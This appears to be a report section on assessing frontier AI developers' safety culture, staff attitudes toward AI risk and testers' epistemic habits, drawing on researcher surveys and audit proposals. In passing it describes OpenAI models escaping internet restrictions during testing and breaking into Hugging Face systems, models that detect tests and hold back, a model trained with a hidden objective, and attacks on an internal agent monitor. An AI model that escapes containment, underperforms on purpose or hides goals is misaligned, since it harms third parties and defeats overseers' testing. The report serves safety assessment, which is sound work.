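# Measuring the attitudes, epistemic habits and safety culture of AI developers as part of safety assessment

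## What is measured, and why tests of models leave a gap

AI safety assessment examines whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether its developer can prevent it. Most of it consists of tests in which people give a model dangerous requests or difficult tasks and record what it does. The developer publishes some of the results. A smaller, newer line of research studies what an AI company's staff believe about the systems they build, how they handle evidence, and how much weight their employer gives to safety when it is expensive. Its methods come largely from nuclear power, aviation, health care and finance. It focuses mainly on frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build models at or near the limit of current capability.

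Two imaginary companies, A and B, each report that their new model gave no harmful answers to 520 dangerous prompts. At A, the staff spent weeks trying to make the model fail. They rephrased the prompts, gave the model tools, tried a version without its safety training, and brought in a colleague who was sure they had missed something. At B, the staff ran the 520 prompts once, saw no failures and stopped. Nobody at B lied, and B's model may be as safe as A's. Still, A's result deserves more trust, and nobody could tell that from the published number.

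To tell the companies apart, an assessor would need to know who chose the prompts and why, how long the staff kept looking after the first pass, how they handled strange answers that didn't count as failures, whether anyone left out a bad result, and whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. Logs, drafts and minutes contain evidence of some of this. But the assessor will also want to know about the next model, which has no logs yet, and for that it helps to know that A's staff would probably search hard again while B's would probably stop again.

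### Attitudes, habits, climate and culture

A disposition is a person's or organisation's stable tendency to think about and act toward AI systems in a certain way. The word covers several things that are easy to confuse, and someone who does well on one may do badly on another.

An attitude is a person's evaluation of AI systems or belief about them, such as how dangerous they are, how far to trust them, or whether they matter morally. A researcher might sincerely believe that her company's next model could kill a great many people, and say so in any survey. But if a rival she considers more reckless than her employer is about to launch, she might halve the test schedule to stay ahead. Her worry would be part of the reason she cut testing, so an assessor would be wrong to take her survey answers as a sign of careful testing.

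An engineer in the same building might find talk of catastrophe silly, yet write down what he expects before each test, look for results that would prove him wrong, and change his mind when he finds them. These are epistemic habits, regular ways of forming and revising judgements. He would score lower than the researcher on a questionnaire about worry, although his test results are more reliable than hers.

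Safety culture is a property of an organisation. It consists of the shared values, assumptions and practices that determine how much weight the organisation gives to safety. A team of ten evaluators can be scrupulous even if their company spends only five minutes on their findings at release meetings and has never delayed a release. An assessor who interviewed only that team would misjudge the company's culture. Surveying everyone and averaging the results wouldn't fully fix this, because the number of careful people matters less than which decisions they can affect.

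Safety climate is how much priority staff think safety really has at a given time. Questionnaires capture climate most directly, and it can shift faster than culture. If a chief executive delays a launch in May, staff surveyed in June may well report that safety comes first, but only the next deadline or two will show whether the company's underlying assumptions have changed.

### What it takes to measure them

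Each of these is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so an assessor has to infer it from indicators. One indicator of safety climate might be how many staff agree that their manager would accept a launch delay for safety reasons.

Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives consistent results. If two auditors read the same interview notes and one calls the company's culture strong while the other calls it poor, the instrument is unreliable, even if one of them is right.

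Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its makers say it measures and supports the conclusions people draw from it. A highly reliable instrument can still lack validity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies on the safety policies they publish, and one criterion is "The company has a strong risk culture". One company scored 75% on it because its policy mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. A second rater would probably give the same text a similar score, but both would be judging only the text, which a company can write whatever its engineers do. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of the company's written commitments but a weak measure of its culture.

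Tests of models have validity problems too. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) treats contamination as a critical one. A model trained on the test answers can score well by recalling them, even if it lacks the capability the test is supposed to detect.

Three more terms recur. A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a stated threshold; companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An audit is an examination of claims and practices against a stated standard, by someone independent of those examined. (Usage varies on this last word. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),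 an expert survey of the evidence on AI risk, also counts reviews that an organisation carries out on itself.)

### Where people shape a finding

People shape a safety finding when they choose the tests, decide how hard to look for failures, interpret odd results, decide what to report, and stop a release or let it go ahead.

A company's choice of tests limits what it can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that existing safety frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks, with less emphasis on others such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. A company can therefore pass all its own tests without testing for those harms. The size of a test also limits what it can show. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test that produces no harmful answers should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that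 a model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate or that it does so at half that rate. If the worrying rate is one answer in 100, 520 prompts with no harmful answers shift the odds toward the safer hypothesis almost fourteenfold. If it is one in 100,000, they shift the odds by about a quarter of one per cent, so a team that chooses a 520-prompt test for a harm that rare is choosing one the model will almost certainly pass under either hypothesis.

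How hard the staff look is what separates A from B, and here too Kaur's analysis is useful, because it drops the idea that a harm rate belongs to the model alone. The rate also depends on the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour (evaluators call this elicitation), on the scoring rule, on the threat the testers have in mind and on how they sample. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a procedure draws out harm from a model of elevated risk, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from a model of acceptable risk. After $n$ independent attempts with no harm, the odds that the model is the risky kind change by the factor

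$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose B's prompts have $q_1 = 0.001$ and $q_0 = 0.0005$. After 520 failed prompts the factor is 0.77, so an assessor who began at 50% ends at about 44%. If A's campaign has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a single failed campaign gives a factor of 0.11 and takes the same assessor from 50% to 10%. B would need roughly 4,400 failed prompts to produce the same change.

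Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the structure, and they are not estimates for any published procedure. The formula also shows why assessors should not reward effort in itself. If A's staff use methods that break safe and unsafe models equally often, $q_1$ equals $q_0$, the factor is 1, and their weeks of work have produced no evidence. So an assessor needs to know both that A's staff tried hard and that their methods can tell a risky model from a safe one. Few published results would allow that judgement. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of how the testers elicited it, is only "a claim about a testing configuration". The evaluation organisation Apollo Research has observed that models which fail a task without tools or preparation often succeed once testers elicit the behaviour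 better.

Test results also depend on how people interpret ambiguous outcomes. Suppose a model gets halfway through a task that would help an attacker and stops. It may lack the skill, the test software may have crashed, or the model may have detected the test and held back, which Kaur notes that models can do. Because failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring, a tired tester has an incentive to record it and move on, whereas an engineer with good epistemic habits runs the test again. Teams can also affect how results are interpreted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, cites research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together.

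As Brundage and colleagues complain, outsiders can seldom tell from public documents the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a negative finding. Outside evaluators don't fully solve this problem, because they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model and so have a reason to phrase their findings gently.

Finally, a company could do everything else in this list well and still release a model that its own staff had found to be dangerous, if that finding did not reach someone who would act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards against catastrophe fail, includes the case in which other priorities override accurate results. Companies differ in who makes the final decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the framework of the chip maker NVIDIA requires a business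 unit leader to approve a model in the second-highest risk class, and only models in the highest class go to an independent committee. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

### The abstraction error

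So far, this section has asked whether a finding about one model can be trusted. Brundage and colleagues add that even a correct finding can mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of a company as enough to judge the whole. They think it is especially likely at frontier developers because risks there arise from interactions between models, internal processes and other software, because much of the relevant activity is secret and changes fast, and because auditors drift toward what is easy to examine.

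They describe four forms. In portfolio blindness, the auditor examines the flagship product but not a riskier internal model or customer version. In configuration drift, the auditor's conclusion holds for the system tested, but the company then connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. Safety may also fail to compose, so that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window contributes to harm as part of an agent, a system that chains many actions together over a long task. In a mismatch of security boundaries, the company defends the public interface well but not the store that holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a thief who takes the weights can use the model without the public safeguards. At least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft.

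Several of these authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their reasoning still seems right, but it supports less than it may appear to. An assessor could answer each of the four forms with more technical work: testing more models, retesting them after every change, testing the assembled system, and attacking the weight store. None of that requires measuring anyone's attitudes or habits.

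Nobody can test everything, so what gets tested depends on people's decisions. Somebody decides which of a company's many models an outsider hears about, and whether a relaxed filter counts as a change worth testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine governance, including safety culture, as well as models, systems and computing hardware. They argue this partly because knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it. An earlier review, Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023), reached a similar position from the history of safety audits in other industries. It attributes most accidents with engineered systems to flawed requirements or mistakes in handling, with the components themselves working as designed, and concludes that the main purpose of a safety audit is to assess and improve an organisation's safety culture. Mökander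 also notes that such audits can turn into box-ticking, which creates a false sense of security that can make accidents more likely.

An incident in 2026 showed the gap between testing models and assessing how companies behave. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a consequence of outsiders usually testing models through an external interface before release. Such testing gives them little view of a developer's own monitoring and containment. The incident doesn't show that anyone's attitude was at fault, because containment can fail even when a company's staff are worried and careful.

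Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to non-public systems, documents or staff. The early trials were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved. Both teams studied agents and safeguards. The agenda that Charnock and colleagues propose for future assessors is also mostly technical, although one item, whether staff properly escalate and review a monitor's warnings, concerns habits. As of January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture,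 although the more demanding audits they propose include staff interviews.

The value of such an assessment depends on three questions. Can anyone measure attitudes, epistemic habits and safety culture in AI companies reliably and validly? Can an outsider check the measurements, given that respondents will usually know which answers look good? And would an assessor who had these measurements as well as tests of models judge A and B differently, and be right more often?

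## Attitudes: what AI researchers believe about the systems they build

Attitudes are easier to study than the epistemic habits or culture of companies A and B, because anyone can email a questionnaire to thousands of AI researchers without asking a company for access. The longest-running series of such surveys began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. However, most people receive these questionnaires because they published at an AI conference, whether or not they build or test the models an assessor cares about.

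### Danger, trust and what the system is

People use "attitudes toward AI" to refer to beliefs about risk, trust in particular systems, and views about what the systems are. A researcher may believe that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. She also trusts particular systems to some degree, which shows when she uses code written by a model without reading it. And she may see the systems as tools like other software, agents with goals of their own, or perhaps beings that can have experiences. One of these attitudes doesn't necessarily predict another, since somebody can fear the systems of 2035 and still rely too heavily on today's.

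Trust in model outputs may be the attitude that matters most in daily safety work. If a team uses one model to grade another's answers and nobody checks the grades, the team can miss failures no matter how worried its members are. Surveys of AI researchers have covered this kind of trust less than they have covered catastrophe. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted various organisations. Respondents gave scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies the highest ratings, but those ratings don't show whether respondents would check a model's work.

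Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides an unintended example of a researcher trusting a model with a step on which much of his survey depended. He had Claude, Anthropic's language model, extract the main objections that AI researchers raise to safety concerns from 42 interview transcripts, and he used them to write his questionnaire. None of the nine statements he then put to respondents would have shown whether they trust models in the same way.

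Testers' views about what a system is could also affect how they test it. A tester who thinks models are tools without goals has little reason to ask whether a model failed a dangerous task on purpose, though she may still check because her company's procedure requires it. An assessor could find out whether these views affect testing by comparing testers' views with the tests they design.

### Turning opinions into a score

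An attitude scale is a set of statements whose ratings combine into one number. To build one, a researcher writes more statements than she needs, some favorable to AI and some unfavorable, and asks a trial group to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She keeps the statements whose ratings rise and fall together, since those probably reflect the same underlying attitude, and drops the rest. Before averaging, she reverses the ratings of the unfavorable statements, so that a rating of $x$ becomes $6-x$. Finally, she checks whether the scores relate to other things as they should, for example whether people with unfavorable scores avoid AI products.

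In 2020, Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published such an instrument for the public, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale. Its twenty statements yield two scores, one for positive attitudes (for instance, that AI offers economic opportunities) and one for negative attitudes (that AI is dangerous, or sinister). Separate scores make sense because people can hold both attitudes. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, yet nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

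A scale built for the public may not work for developers. One of Schepman and Rodway's negative statements is that AI systems make many errors. A member of the public who agrees is probably expressing distrust. An evaluator at A who has just spent a week collecting errors would agree because it is true, and her score would become more negative as a result. The word "AI" is also too broad for her. She may trust a coding assistant, distrust a model that plans chemical syntheses, and have no single attitude toward AI to measure. Before using the scale on developers, an assessor would have to give it to both groups and check that answers to the statements correlate in the same way in each, a property called measurement invariance.

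Field's nine statements come closer, because they began as AI researchers' own objections, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He reports each statement separately, so they don't form a scale, but two of them can show how scoring works. Academics gave an average rating of 3.27 to the claim that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 3.95 to the claim that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Reversing the first rating gives 2.73, and averaging that with the second gives a "concern score" of 3.34. The same calculation gives 3.07 for people in industry and 4.57 for safety researchers.

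That ranking looks plausible, but the decimals in the published averages are consistent with groups of only fourteen people from industry and seven safety researchers. The two statements also may not belong on one scale. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing others put it at 20% can reasonably hold both views, but the concern score would put her in the middle, with people who have no opinion.

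### What researchers answered

Most of the evidence comes from four surveys. One is by Zhang and colleagues and another is by Field. The third is the latest AI Impacts round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, a 2026 article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes its method and results. The fourth is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025).

| Survey | Answers collected | People invited | Answers analysed | Response rate |
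|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 3,030 authors at two AI conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 9,407 authors at leading conferences and in one journal | 582 | 6.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 authors from six conferences and journals | 1,580 | 10%, before screening |
| Field | published 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly conference authors | 111 | about 10% |

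In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" and 68% answered that it should have more priority. The figure was 49% in a similar 2016 survey, but the definition of AI safety changed between the two, so the new wording may explain part of the rise. The 2019 definition included making systems more robust and more trustworthy, so a researcher who wanted fewer self-driving cars to crash and one who feared extinction could both answer "much more". Respondents also didn't have to weigh safety against anything else. Everyone at an AI company could favour more safety in general and still object to a two-week delay.

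AI Impacts asks researchers what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In the December 2024 round, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, as Portfolio reports. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. These figures cover both extinction and disempowerment, so a respondent might have been thinking mainly of a future in which people survive without power. Researchers may be poor forecasters of something that has never happened, but their answers still show what they think.

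Some answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date for even odds was 2098. Different definitions may explain part of the 56-year gap, but the survey's analysts don't know why it is so large. Answers to the extinction question varied less with framing. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, three of the four versions asked in 2023 produced a median answer of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. This is good evidence that the answers are consistent but weaker evidence that they are considered opinions, because people who had never thought about the matter might also settle on a small round number.

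Opinion is more divided on what AI systems are. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that someone can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that AI should advance soon or as fast as possible. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect self-preservation drives and want more caution.

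Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. His clusters are groups of beliefs that often go together, but they don't sort researchers into two camps. An assessor who knew that an engineer regards AI as a tool could not safely guess what she thinks about off switches.

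Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers about subjective experience, which they defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system had it in 2024, a 25% chance that one would have it by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The mean for 2024 was about 12%, so a minority already took the possibility seriously.

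Their results also help to interpret one of Field's. He found that 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, "now or in the future", may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Agreement need not reflect concern about today's models. A researcher who thinks that today's models feel nothing, but that AIs in 2100 might, would agree with the statement and have no reason to treat today's models differently. Dreksler and colleagues' own questionnaire has a similar problem. In it, 68% of researchers agreed that developers should begin putting safeguards in place now, but the item did not specify which risks the safeguards should address or whom they should protect. Some researchers may have been thinking of protecting AI systems and others of protecting people.

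### Who is missing

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in December 2024 did not answer. If $r$ is the share of invited people who respond and $p$ is the share of respondents who hold some view, then the share of all invited people who hold it could be anywhere from

$$rp \quad\text{to}\quad rp + (1-r).$$

With $r = 0.10$ and $p = 0.51$ (the share of respondents who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more), the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It is unlikely to be near either end, but ruling out the ends requires some evidence about the people who did not respond.

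There is a little evidence on whether the researchers who answer these surveys differ from those who don't. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and their work was cited less. Even when groups respond at equal rates, the worried members of each group may be keener to answer. Dreksler and colleagues reduced this risk by mentioning AI but not consciousness in their invitation and by paying respondents the equivalent of $50, which gave people without strong feelings about machine minds a reason to take part.

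Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who choose to attend an event about extinction from AI are unusually worried about it.

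A worse gap for an assessor of frontier developers is the limited data on the researchers who work there. The AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably under-represents them, because the companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the team drew its list. Field reports that about 66% of his respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry, but not how many worked at a frontier developer. Dreksler and colleagues describe their sample as a general one and call for studies of the people who develop frontier systems.

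We would learn little about staff at frontier developers from a larger survey of the same kind, because such a small group hardly moves the average. Suppose that 50 of the 1,489 people who answered AI Impacts' extinction questions worked at frontier developers. The overall mean would be 18.2%, the figure AI Impacts obtained across the three versions, if those 50 gave an average of 40% and everyone else 17.4%, or if they gave 5% and everyone else 18.7%. The published result is therefore compatible with frontier staff being more than twice as worried as the other respondents, or far less worried.

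For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at universities and some at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about scenarios in which AI improves itself explosively. If this difference holds more widely, surveys made up mostly of academics understate how much change company researchers expect. But a sample of 25 is too small to establish that, and researchers may expect explosive growth without fearing it.

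### Letters, posts and resignations

Some staff at frontier AI companies state their views publicly, outside any survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher still at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

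*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed, and safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic.

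These statements are good evidence of what the people who made them believe, because expressing an alarming view under your own name, when your current or former employer might not welcome it, takes more conviction than answering a survey question. They are poor evidence for Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" in general, because nobody knows how many of these people's colleagues think such talk is absurd but don't want to post about it.

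Open letters have the same defect. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatures doesn't show what share of AI scientists agree, because someone who didn't sign may disagree, may never have seen the statement, may object to one word, or may have a contract that makes signing unwise. Signatories may also agree on very little else, since a person who thinks the risk is 1% and one who thinks it is 50% can both want it to be a priority.

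Counts of signatures by employer are hard to interpret. If forty people at company A sign a letter and five at company B do, A's staff may be more worried, B's lawyers may have warned employees about signing, or a well-liked colleague at A may have passed the letter around. A confidential survey offered to every employee of both companies would separate these explanations better, provided that people felt safe enough to answer honestly.

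### From attitude to conduct

Even if such a survey showed that A's staff were much more worried than B's, an assessor would still need to know whether worried people behave differently. The public statements above aren't encouraging, because people who share a fear of AI have drawn opposite conclusions even about where to work, which is a separate question from how they run tests. Nanda stays, and told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic employee in the series, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Coxon also left, and Hubinger hadn't.

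*Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies that measured people's attitudes and then their later behaviour, and found an average correlation of 0.38. If half of a company's testers were worried about AI and half of all its testers reran doubtful results, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 69% of the worried testers reran them, against 31% of the others. This difference is useful if nothing better is available, but an assessor who judged individual testers by their worry would be wrong about nearly a third of them. The studies were also not about AI testers, so the correlation for them may differ.

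A correlation also doesn't show that changing an attitude would change what people do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran tested this more directly in a 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, the experiments moved intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Changed intentions had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over it. Such lack of control is common in AI companies, where a tester may intend to delay an unsafe release but have no power to do so.

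This is a reason to be careful with one result from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These stated intentions about an imagined event may show how strongly researchers feel, but a company would be unwise to use them to predict how many staff would leave.

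In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. Both figures are self-reported, and some researchers may have wanted to please an interviewer they had liked.

Attitude questions predict a behaviour better when they are about that specific behaviour. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about birth control and then recorded whether they used the pill over the next two years. Pill use had a correlation of only 0.08 with attitudes toward birth control in general, but 0.57 with attitudes toward using the pill during those two years. An assessor who wants to know whether B's staff will investigate odd results should therefore ask what they think of spending two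 days on an odd result a week before a launch, rather than whether they think AI is dangerous.

Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín found in a 2006 meta-analysis that attitudes also predict later behaviour better when they are stable and come easily to mind, and that direct experience helps make them so. By that standard, a tester's view of a model she has worked with for months should predict more about her behaviour than her view of machine consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who have thought little about AI's subjective experience may give unstable answers, and that answers to their survey may not match what researchers do or prioritise.

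Beliefs about AI risk may be fairly stable, at least against brief arguments. Field had his respondents rate the nine statements, read a short text, and rate them again. One text was an argument about AI risk by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and another was a news article that mentioned no catastrophe. Ratings shifted slightly toward concern, but the data were too weak to show that any of the texts had an effect. Researchers may hold firm views, or a few minutes of reading may be too little to change them.

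### Whether to score beliefs at all

If a regulator gave each company a safety score that rose with its staff's concern about AI, the staff would soon learn which answers help their employer. Managers would have a reason to hire people who profess worry, and a sceptical engineer would become a liability however carefully he tested systems. The company's score would rise, but it would have fewer people inclined to question a popular alarm, and it would treat scientific disagreement as a matter of loyalty.

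This objection is serious because researchers at the same conferences give answers from near zero to near certainty on the extinction question, and nobody knows which answers are correct. Whoever writes the scoring rule has to choose a side, even if they don't notice.

Field's study shows how this could happen. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on) were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. He may be right, but the correlation was only −0.23, and people who are already worried are more likely to read about what worries them. Most of his safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, where they would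 have met the term anyway. He also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A regulator who took familiarity with the safety literature as a sign of good judgement would be favouring people who had read it and agreed with it.

An assessor could keep the survey and publish only group results. This may make individuals more candid, but it protects them poorly in a small team. If six of seven testers rate a statement 4 and one rates it 1, the average is 3.6, and anyone who knows the team can guess who the sceptic is. Publishing only group results also does not stop a company from hiring people who will give the right answers.

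Asking researchers about their practices is better than asking about their beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of researchers agreed that institutions should discuss the possible harms of research before publishing it. An assessor could ask instead whether anyone held such a discussion about the respondent's last paper, who attended, and what changed as a result. Researchers can truthfully answer yes whatever they believe about AI risk, and the assessor can check their answers against meeting minutes and paper drafts. A researcher who worries about AI risk but halves her testing schedule to beat a rival would rightly do badly on such questions.

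Beliefs would still be useful if the assessor looked at how they vary within a team and did not score the average. Suppose ten testers rate the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals. In one team, all ten answer 3. In another, five answer 1 (disagree) and five answer 5 (agree). Both averages are 3, but the second team contains people who would look for different failures. The five who disagree would probably want to test whether a model hides what it can do, while the five who agree might focus on software faults and careless users. Whether this difference helps the company depends on whether both groups have a say in the test plan and on how they respond when a result contradicts their beliefs.

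## Epistemic habits: how well developers' judgements follow the evidence

Two testers who disagree about what AI systems are can still agree on what would count as evidence and change their minds when they see it. Whether they do depends on their epistemic habits. When testers are well calibrated, about 70% of the results they call 70% likely occur. Good testers also revise their views by roughly the right amount when the evidence changes, and they look for results that would prove them wrong. They write down what they expect before they run a test, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

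An assessor can score developers' epistemic habits more fairly than their beliefs about AI risk. Nobody knows who is right about whether AI will cause human extinction, but an assessor can check a developer's forecast of a test result soon after the test, whatever the developer believes about long-term risk.

### Questionnaires and exercises

The best-known questionnaire on such habits is the actively open-minded thinking scale, which grew out of work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Respondents rate their agreement with open-minded statements, such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs", and closed-minded ones, such as that changing your mind is a sign of weakness. Researchers score the answers like those on an attitude scale.

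In 2013 Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers gave the scale to people and then asked them to estimate uncertain quantities. In some of the experiments, participants could choose how much information to gather first. The researchers also measured grit, enjoyment of thinking, and the tendency to hold out for the best option. Only open-mindedness predicted accuracy, apparently because open-minded people collected more information before they answered. The staff of companies A and B differed in a similar way, mainly in how long they kept looking. However, when Mellers and other colleagues used the scale in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, scores were only weakly related to accuracy.

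The scale would be a poor way to rate companies because it measures what people believe good thinking is. A tester at B can sincerely agree that people should consider contrary evidence, then stop after one pass through the 520 prompts. Respondents can also easily tell which answers would make them look good.

An exercise is harder to fake. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two, proposed triples like 8, 10, 12, heard "yes" every time, and announced the wrong rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order, which trying 1, 2, 7 would have suggested. Only six students found it without announcing a wrong rule first.

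A tester who believes that a model refuses to discuss poisons, and checks by sending it fifty blunt requests for poison, is running only tests that she expects to confirm her belief. An assessor could look for this habit by giving her a practice model with a hidden flaw and recording what she tries and when she gives up. In a similar experiment in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had far less access to the model, so the result shows more about access than about the teams' habits. To learn about habits, an assessor would have to give every team the same access and the same time.

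Revision is harder to score, because the assessor must know how far the evidence should have moved someone. Suppose a team gives even odds that its model can complete a dangerous task. Its test detects 80% of the models that can do the task and gives a false alarm on 10% of those that can't. The model fails the test. The probability that it can do the task after all should now be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18.$$

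A team that still says 45% has ignored most of its own evidence, and one that says 1% is claiming more than the test supports. The 80% and the 10% are also estimates, and a team that wants to defend its old view can dispute them after seeing the result, so it helps to write them down before running the test.

An easier sign to check is how people revise their judgements over time. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied a four-year tournament with almost 500 geopolitical questions and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first judgement or to make rare, large changes. An assessor could look for the same pattern in a company's successive risk estimates, although a team might also revise rarely because little had happened.

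### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability someone gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 0.

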